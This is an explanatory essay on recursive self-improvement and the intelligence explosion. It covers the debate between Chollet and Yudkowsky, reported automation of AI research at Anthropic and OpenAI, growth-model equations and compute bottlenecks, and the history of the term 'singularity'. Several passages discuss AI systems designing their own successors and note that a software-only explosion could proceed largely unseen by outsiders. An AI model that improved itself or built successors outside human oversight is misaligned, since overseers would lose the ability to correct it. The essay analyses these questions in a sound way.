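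Chollet also argued that general intelligence does not exist, citing a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the theorem counts worlds with no patterns, which are irrelevant to ours. He illustrates this with an old rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), so after four heads in a row, the probability of a fifth is 5/6. The rule doesn't help with a fair coin, but it eventually learns the bias of any other. A person can also notice that heads and tails strictly alternate, which the rule would miss. Some learners are therefore more general than others in any world that has regularities.

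His main example of intelligence growing quickly without human culture is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Within three days it far surpassed human players, who had built up knowledge of the game over centuries. But Go suits this kind of learning unusually well. The rules are complete and a computer can play and score huge numbers of games, so the program needed no environment outside the machine. AI research is only partly like that. A computer can check whether new code runs faster, but someone usually has to train a model to find out whether an idea for training large models works.

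Experience with language models also partly supports Chollet. Zhang and colleagues reviewed systems that try to improve themselves and found that most soon level off. One method, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, stops helping after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct mistakes in their reasoning, and their revisions sometimes make the answers worse. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, relies on tests that people designed to identify which changes are improvements.

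None of this rules out an intelligence explosion, because what improves could be an entire AI laboratory rather than a single program, including its researchers, AI agents, computers, experiments and test results. An agent is an AI system that can carry out a series of actions by itself, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. Better agents would write better research tools, produce better training data and build better tests, so much of the environment would improve along with the AI. Yudkowsky similarly writes that it matters little whether one imagines a single agent or a hundred, provided that they act coherently. Some critics stress the importance of the body and culture, and Chalmers replies that AI developers can build these in.

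Chollet accepts that civilisation as a whole improves itself and that better AI will contribute, so his disagreement with Yudkowsky is largely about speed. Chollet thinks civilisation's progress is roughly linear and will remain so, whereas Yudkowsky points to the long exponential growth of the world economy. A laboratory that automates its own work would be much smaller than a civilisation and could change faster, but it would still need chips, electricity and money from outside.

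### Whether general AI has to come first

Many accounts begin with general AI. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad writes that perhaps the best-known form of the hypothesis he criticises is that artificial agents grow in general intelligence through recursive self-improvement. But Chalmers shows that the argument does not need general intelligence.

He replaces it with two abilities, G and H. G is any ability that amplifies itself, so that a system with more of it is proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Programming ability might be an example. H is an ability that people care about for its own sake, such as solving scientific problems. If people can build systems with more G than they have themselves, and if enough G always brings more H, then both will explode unless a defeater prevents it.

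This version requires only that a system be good at the right task. Chalmers even allows that the process could begin with a system well below the human level overall, if it could improve itself. But an explosion in G might do little to improve other abilities. Systems that become superb programmers might be no better at making peace or running a hospital, and nobody can settle by logic alone how closely such abilities are linked.

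The most plausible candidate for G today is AI research itself. A system that can do the work of AI researchers would have to write code, design experiments, interpret the results and choose what to try next. It wouldn't have to drive a car or comfort a patient, so it might arrive well before general AI in the strict sense. But one startup founder whom Field and colleagues interviewed suggested that uneven systems would get stuck wherever they lacked competence. As long as people still work in the laboratory, though, they can do the parts that AI does badly.

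*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists four possible pathways from general AI to superintelligence: recursive improvement, larger scale, new kinds of AI and large collectives of agents. These pathways can operate together.

The first is better code and designs. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold each year, largely through many small improvements. AI could therefore contribute a great deal without any revolutionary ideas.

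AI can also select or create better training data for its successors. Genewein and colleagues think this is plausibly happening already through models that reason at length before they answer. Zhang and colleagues explain that this approach risks "model collapse", in which models trained on the unfiltered output of earlier models lose variety and quality. AI-made data is most promising in fields such as mathematics and programming, where something other than the model can check the answers.

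The third contribution comes from the number of AI agents. In what Ord calls a "labour explosion", cheaper AI means more agents, and their discoveries may make the next agents cheaper still. A large group of cooperating agents might achieve things that none of its members could alone, but groups of people often lose much of their effort to poor communication, and AI agents might too.

Whether a process counts as recursive self-improvement depends partly on how much of this work the definition requires AI to take over. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use the term only for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. They wrote that AI had not reached that point. But Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios'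 *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The broader meaning used here includes cases where AI helps and people still do much of the work. The difference matters in practice because AI research could accelerate substantially before anyone fully automates it, as the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) argued in a review of an Anthropic risk report.

### How far the automation of AI research has come

Favaro and Clark divide the making of an AI model into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, and research, which means choosing experiments and interpreting the results. AI has gone further in engineering than in research. In May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

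Favaro and Clark say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much as they could have without it. Favaro and Clark think the true figure was somewhat lower. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions, and warned that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

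Tests with a fixed task avoid that problem. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original program left, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. The task also has an exactly defined goal, which research often lacks.

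Another Anthropic experiment gave Claude agents more freedom. They investigated whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Their score was how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

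Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. Its staff collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether Claude's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. The best model beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, however, the models won only about 20% of the time. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the models' judgement is improving than that it is better than people's.

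Favaro and Clark think people still have the advantage in "research taste", which includes choosing the problems that matter and recognising dead ends. They think AI may acquire it in time, as it learned to explain why a joke is funny. Even if it doesn't, they argue, most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, work that Claude already does well.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also reported that, before June, agents worked fewer hours than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August, the organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

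Hours of agent work measure activity, so an agent that spends all day on a bad idea adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery. OpenAI's other figures show how much the agents still depend on people. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning accounted for very little of what the agents wrote. Researchers were running more experiments than before, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly, so the agents were not responsible for the whole increase.

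Anthropic's research has sped up less than its code output has grown. In its August 2026 risk report, the company concluded that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). An engineer can add eight times as much code without the company making nearly eight times as much progress, because someone still has to review the code, wait for experiments and decide what to do with the results.

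### What AI researchers expect

Researchers were divided about an intelligence explosion well before AI could do any of this work. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. About 29% of those who answered thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% thought the chances were about even, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The survey predates today's language models, so it is a poor guide to current opinion.

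Field and colleagues' 25 interviews from August and September 2025 are more recent and detailed, but they cover a much less representative group. The team invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Seven of them had written relevant papers, eight came through conference workshops, and ten came through personal contacts or other interviewees' recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were at universities. The team looked for people with different views, including sceptics, but many of those it approached had already written or thought about self-improving AI.

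Seventeen interviewees expected AI to become good at programming first and then gradually take over more of the research. Field and colleagues describe three stages. AI first speeds up researchers' work, then handles parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally completes whole cycles of research by itself. OpenAI's figures for August 2026 fit the second stage best, with agents doing long tasks and people choosing the priorities.

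Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through step-by-step improvements, while those at universities more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. The company researchers said they had seen earlier objections to AI progress proved wrong. But people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, which need to impress investors. Academics also face pressure, and one doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

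All but two of the 25 interviewees were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as though it were a natural consequence of automating AI research. This does not mean they predicted one, since the interviewers had introduced the scenario, and people can discuss the consequences of an event they doubt will happen. Sixteen of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, although only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Twenty interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but people can reasonably worry about a disaster they think is unlikely.

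Fifteen interviewees distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. Anthropic's comparison of next steps suggests that AI has since improved at part of this. But some of the doubters meant more ambitious ideas. One doctoral student didn't think the language models of 2025 could produce ideas that change the direction of a whole field. The student added that nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance, which makes it hard to test for the ability to produce one.

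## When self-improvement speeds up and when it slows down

AI systems already do part of the work of building better AI, so a version of Good's loop exists, but most feedback loops don't end in an explosion. Am I Stronger Yet?'s *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives evolution as an example. A fitter species becomes more numerous, which creates more chances for useful mutations, and mutation rates can themselves evolve, yet no biological singularity has followed. Smartphone sales and capabilities grew explosively from 2010 to about 2015, and then the market was full.

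In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky uses an example about money to explain the difference between a one-time gain and compounding growth. Someone earns $100,000 a year, spends all of it, and then buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. The person's money now helps to earn more money, but total earnings still rise in a straight line, at $100,500 a year instead of $100,000. They would grow exponentially only if the person kept putting part of every gain into new bonds. Similarly, a tool that doubles researchers' output once makes progress twice as fast, but progress then stays at that speed.

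Whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down therefore depends on the strength of the loop. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more capable a system becomes when it applies its abilities to improving itself. Economists now study the same question with equations first developed to explain ordinary economic growth.

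### A model of how ideas accumulate

The most common starting point is a model the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI, the quantity that grows is usually algorithmic efficiency, *A*. When *A* doubles, developers need half as much computing power to reach the same level of ability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

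In Jones's model, the amount by which *A* rises each year depends on the quantity of research labour, *L*, and on how far *A* has already come:

yearly increase in *A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

The sign ^ means "to the power of", and δ (delta) is a researcher's productivity. The other two Greek letters determine whether progress speeds up.

λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, they make it only 62% faster, because some of them repeat each other's work or spend their time coordinating.

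β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size can go on doubling efficiency at the same pace for ever. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes that team 41% longer than the one before, and if β is 0.9, it takes 87% longer.

So whenever β is above zero, a workforce of constant size will make progress more and more slowly. Technology as a whole has still kept growing for centuries, which Jones explained by arguing that better technology supported a larger population, which supplied more researchers. AI companies have expanded their workforces much faster. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that staff at the leading companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. No company could keep that up for long with human staff, because it would soon run out of qualified people.

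### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose that AI can do all of the research as well as people can. Ord shows how this changes the model. The amount of research labour becomes the computing power available to run AI researchers, *C*, multiplied by their efficiency:

*L* = *C* × *A*

If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

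yearly increase in *A* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

With computing power held constant, the exponent 1 + λ − β determines how growth changes. Growth accelerates if the exponent is above 1 (λ > β), is exponential if it is exactly 1 (λ = β), and gradually fades if it is below 1 (λ < β).

Two made-up cases, both with λ = 0.7, show why. When efficiency doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles, and together they do 1.62 times as much useful research. If β is 0.5, the next doubling is 1.41 times as hard. The extra research more than makes up for this, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. If β is 0.9, the next doubling is 1.87 times as hard. The extra research isn't enough, so it takes about 1.15 times as long.

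The table follows these cases, and the borderline case between them, when the first doubling takes a year.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent (1 + λ − β) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| Time for all ten | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient. The outcomes differ greatly even though λ is the same throughout and β varies by less than a factor of two, so forecasting an explosion from this model requires fairly accurate measurements of both.

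AI labour can make progress much faster without making it accelerate. If a constant number of people did all the research and β was 0.9, the tenth doubling would take about 274 years, compared with three and a half years in the fading case.

The model is highly simplified. It switches abruptly from human labour to AI labour, whereas companies automate research gradually. Ord notes that Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden built a model in 2025 that combines the two, with AI's share of the work growing as it becomes more efficient. When the exponent is above 1, the equation eventually gives infinite efficiency, so it must stop matching reality at some point.

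### Software, chip design and chip production

The equation describes a loop that runs through software alone, in which AI improves the algorithms, training data and other techniques that go into its successors. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes this loop from two others. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other it helps to build more of them by running factories and, in time, robots.

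The loops through chips would raise *C*, which the software model holds constant, but they would be slower than the software loop. A company can try a new training method on the chips it already owns, while a new chip design has to be manufactured before anyone can use it. Making many more chips requires new factories, machines and power stations, which would take a long time to build even if AI planned the work perfectly. This delay is the main reason to think an intelligence explosion could begin in software. An explosion there would also attract less notice, since a company can make its algorithms ten times as efficient without building anything outsiders could see.

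Revenue creates another feedback loop. Better AI brings in more money, which the company spends on chips and data to improve its AI further. Cunningham and colleagues think this already happens within individual AI companies, whether or not AI has a large effect on the wider economy. In their model the strengths of the loops add up, so a software loop that is too weak to sustain itself might still be part of a combination that does. However, if the combined growth depends on new data centres, it is limited by how fast they can be built.

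### Experiments, data and people

AI research takes computing power as well as thinking, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. If the number of AI researchers grows while the supply of chips stays the same, they may have to wait to run experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how much this matters using the "elasticity of substitution", which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, labour can replace computing power, perhaps because clever researchers learn as much from a small experiment as others would from a large one. In that case the condition above still applies, and λ must exceed β.

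If the elasticity is exactly 1, only part of λ counts towards the exponent. If labour and computing power contribute equally to research, for example, the exponent in the accelerating case above falls from 1.2 to 0.85, and self-improvement slows down instead of speeding up.

If the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor is below 1, computing power limits how much research gets done, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

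The estimate of the elasticity of substitution uses data on how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024, as computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. The result depended on the version of the economic model. Counting raw computing power gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means the two inputs were good substitutes. Counting the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest AI models gave −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this value was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

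With only 27 observations, the study can't show which version is right. It also assumes that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. The estimates would hardly change if the true proportion was different but constant, but the second could be badly wrong if the proportion changed over time, because it depends on how many large experiments each company could run. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its R&D computing power in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs, which makes a constant proportion of one third harder to believe.

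A related worry is that many algorithmic improvements help only when developers also train larger models. One study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold each year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If this gap is inherent in how algorithms improve, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of useful discoveries. But the gap might instead reflect what companies have looked for. While their supply of chips was growing several-fold each year, they had little reason to search for methods that work best with few chips. An AI system that had to improve itself with a fixed number of chips would have a strong reason to search for such methods.

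The loop can also stall because AI is better at improving some parts of the process than others. Suppose training a model takes two steps that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one. Making that step ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million. Making it a million times cheaper still leaves the total just over $50 million, so the loop can at most halve the cost. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", because progress may accelerate strongly until the other step makes up most of the cost. For the same reason, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

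Data could be another such step. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI can write huge numbers of mathematics problems, discard the answers that fail a check and train the next model on the rest. This method helps less with judgement or with tasks whose results take months to appear. Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from algorithms, and one cited by Cunningham and colleagues argues that most of it was really progress in data.

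Some parts of research still need people. Without human help, OpenAI's models completed only 86% of the company's shortest research tasks, which a person could finish within 15 minutes. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam stresses this figure because fully automated research would have to string many tasks together. If each task had an independent 86% chance of succeeding without help, a chain of ten would succeed only 22% of the time. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a similar limit at his company. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

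### Thorstad's objections and the case for acceleration

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that machine intelligence would grow fast enough for long enough to produce a singularity. He thinks a claim of such unusual growth needs unusually strong evidence, and that the evidence from other fields mostly counts against it. Good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Doubling the number of components on a chip, for example, takes many times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress also tends to be limited by whichever part of a process can't speed up. And large increases in resources have often produced modest gains. Computing power grew exponentially for decades, while the ratings of chess programs rose roughly in a straight line.

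The chess example is weaker than it looks because each extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. Linear growth in ratings is therefore exponential growth in odds, and no one knows which of these measures better represents intelligence.

Thorstad's point about ideas is stronger, but in Jones's model it shows only that β is above zero. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson accept this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and ask whether returns diminish quickly enough to cancel the effect of a growing AI workforce. They compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. If efficiency more than doubles each time research effort doubles, λ is larger than β, and the loop would accelerate once AI took over the research. They conclude that software has probably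 improved fast enough to meet this condition.

A weakness of their comparison is that it measures research effort only by the number of researchers, although companies were also buying far more computing power for experiments. If those experiments produced some of the progress, each researcher contributed less than the comparison implies, and adding AI researchers without more computing power would achieve less. Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a less favourable result with their own model. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

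The other half of the comparison is λ, the value of adding more researchers. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, thinks forecasts of an explosion overestimate this value. In an illustrative model by Eth and Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as much, so λ equals 1. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.4, above the maximum in Jones's model.

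Experiments with large groups of agents suggest much lower values of λ. Naam finds that gains on hard problems shrink quickly as the number of agents rises, and sometimes stop. Lower values would severely limit the loop because a company would need many more agents to double its rate of progress: four times as many if λ were 0.5, 32 times as many at 0.2, and more than a thousand times as many at 0.1.

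Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run, seemingly because they could not find harder improvements. Human contributors spent about $2,500 worth of labour on each 1% of improvement, and their returns held up much better.

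However, in 2026 about 10,000 OpenAI agents working in parallel solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in an 88-hour run. We can't infer λ from that result, since nobody knows whether 1,000 agents would have managed it almost as quickly, but it shows that large groups of agents can solve more than easy problems. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, argues that AI research resembles mathematics because people can check the results and give AI thousands of rounds of practice. He expects algorithmic progress to become radically faster once AI matches the best human researchers. His comparison is weaker for ideas that require a large training run to check.

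### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure the strength of the self-improvement loop directly, using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives the strength of the whole loop, and if the product is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

Their loop has three links:

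- **From research to efficiency.** Both efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year, so this elasticity is about 1. In Jones's terms it equals λ divided by β.
- **From efficiency to ability.** They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The elasticity is about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
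- **From ability to research.** This is how much more research a company gets done for each point that its AI gains. Almost nobody has measured it.

Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is close to 1, the third link has to be at least about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by about 15%.

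The available evidence suggests that engineers become about 9% more productive with each point that a model's score rises. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A gain of about 9% a point compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points.

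With these numbers, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points to the index, which increases research effort by about 48%. But research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress at a steady pace, so the loop speeds up progress but is too weak to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would put the true figure below 9%. They also think the figure is rising, and an average since early 2025 could hide a stronger effect from the newest models. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

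The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It relies on efficiency tripling each year, but the highest cited estimate is tenfold. Changing only that number in the formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% estimate would exceed. But the share of OpenAI's research computing power used to run its own coding models grew 100-fold in six months of 2026. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort achieves less, and the threshold is higher than 15%.

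Naam is more sceptical. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 9% and 15% give a factor of only about 1.7.

Much of the gap probably comes from how gains in research are measured. The 9% figure uses researchers' own estimates of how much more they produce. Naam emphasises results at OpenAI, where each researcher used 124 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If 1.6 replaces 4 in the calculation above, the third link falls from 9% a point to about 3%, which is a fifth of the threshold and at the milder end of Naam's range. The substitution is rough, because it combines one company's experiments with another's models, and a researcher might well run better experiments rather than more of them.

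An estimate by Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, lies between the two. He started from the eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic's engineers add each day and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. A doubling would put the third link at a little over 4% per point. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

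METR had much better access for a study it published in November 2026. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

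This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. It doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic kept adding computing power throughout, and even a weak loop speeds up progress while other inputs are growing. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions sceptics who attribute the growth in Anthropic's models' abilities to the company's spending on computing power, which has risen even faster.

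The study also shows that individual productivity estimates are a poor measure of a whole company's progress. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because employees had answered with little thought. If everyone were 12 times as productive and nothing else held research back, progress should have accelerated by much more than a factor of two.

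METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress over the following twelve months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study. Outsiders can't easily check its reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

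Companies could reduce the uncertainty without revealing such details. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing what they achieve. Since that would be expensive, they also propose surveying managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, a shortage of computing power would soon limit the progress a large AI workforce could make.

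## Whether an intelligence explosion leads to a singularity

According to Techopedia's definition, an intelligence explosion leads to a singularity. Whether this is true depends on the meaning of "singularity", which writers have used for at least four things: an end to human affairs as we know them, a limit to prediction, a long period of accelerating change, and an infinite value in an equation. An intelligence explosion could bring about some of these without the others.

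### Von Neumann, Vinge and Kurzweil

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his colleague and friend, recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. In that one sentence of a long article, Ulam doesn't mention intelligent machines or make clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". In mathematics, a function behaves so wildly near an essential singularity that it comes arbitrarily close to every value, so they may have been thinking of disorder rather than infinite growth.

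An intelligence explosion would probably cause this kind of singularity if it lasted long enough and its effects spread beyond AI companies. But five years of AI progress in six months could leave most people's lives much as they were, at least for a while. This kind of singularity could also happen without an intelligence explosion, for example if a nuclear war ended human affairs as we know them.

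Vernor Vinge tied the singularity to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In a 1983 magazine column, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he compared this event to the centre of a black hole and said the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". He thought this was already a practical problem for science fiction writers, because they could no longer write a believable story set more than a century ahead unless a nuclear war had held back progress.

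In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality ...". He thought von Neumann had still been talking about normal progress, whereas Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. That intelligence didn't have to be artificial. Besides intelligent computers, Vinge considered large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

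An intelligence explosion that produced superintelligence would largely fit Vinge's description, but one that stopped below the human level would not. The limit to prediction is also only partial. Someone playing chess against a much stronger program can't predict its moves, but can safely predict that it will win. People might likewise be able to predict that a superintelligence would achieve its goals, even if they couldn't predict how.

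The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who brought the term to a wide audience, thinks technological progress can be predicted. In his view, each advance helps produce the next, and technology improves along smooth curves that people can use to estimate when future inventions will arrive. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* gives Kurzweil's dates as about 2029 for human-level machine intelligence and about 2045 for a merging of human and machine intelligence. This kind of singularity requires only that the long trend continues. An intelligence explosion would be more likely to break the trend, because progress would suddenly outpace it.

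Yudkowsky (2007) argued that these ideas belong to three separate schools, which he called Accelerating Change (Kurzweil), the Event Horizon (Vinge) and the Intelligence Explosion (Good and himself). Each school has a modest core claim and a strong claim. The core claims, which support one another, are that technology speeds up its own progress, that minds smarter than ours would make the future very strange, and that such minds could make themselves smarter still.

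The strong claims about the singularity conflict with one another. Extending today's trend in computer hardware to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong form of Vinge's Event Horizon, in which nobody can predict what happens after that arrival. It also contradicts the strong form of the intelligence explosion, in which progress speeds up enormously once machines do the thinking. The Event Horizon and the intelligence explosion also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky doesn't explain how. He expects self-improving minds to rapidly become superintelligent, which is a prediction about minds that Vinge considers unpredictable.

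Using "singularity" loosely is often harmless because few people need the strong claims. It becomes a problem when someone combines Good's feedback loop with Kurzweil's dates, because the loop would be a reason to distrust the dates.

### From exponential growth to infinity

The mathematical meaning is the only one precise enough for calculation, and it is the subject of Ord's analysis from August 2026. He begins with the model that economists commonly use:

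yearly increase in *A* = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *A* is the AI's ability or efficiency, *k* is a constant, and *r* is the exponent, which equals 1 + λ − β in Jones's model. Growth is exponential if *r* is 1, and *A* becomes infinite in a finite time if *r* is even slightly above 1.

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (2003) worked out when this happens. If *A* starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 per unit of time, the singularity comes after 1/(*r* − 1) units. That is one unit when *r* is 2, ten when it is 1.1 and 100 when it is 1.01. The singularity disappears only when *r* reaches 1. In the earlier example with an exponent of 1.2 and a first doubling of one year, *A* would become infinite after about 7.7 years.

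In this model, all growth that is faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. Suppose instead that

yearly increase in *A* = *A* × log *A*

The percentage growth rate is now log *A*, which rises with *A*, so growth is still faster than exponential. But a logarithm rises so slowly that *A* remains finite at every date. It grows as a double exponential, *A*₀^(*e*^*t*), where *A*₀ is its starting value and *t* is time. If the growth rate were multiplied by a suitable constant, *A* would square every year, going from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and the number of zeros would double each year.

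To test any such formula, write *f*(*A*) for the speed of progress at level *A*. Each small gain, d*A*, then takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), and the time needed to get from *A*₀ to infinity is the sum of all these times:

*t*\* = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to infinity

If *t*\* is finite, a singularity occurs at that time. For *f*(*A*) = *A*² and a starting value of 1, *t*\* is 1. For *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, the time needed to reach level *A* grows as log(log *A*). Although log(log *A*) is only about 5.4 when *A* is 10¹⁰⁰, it has no upper limit, so *A* does not reach infinity in finite time.

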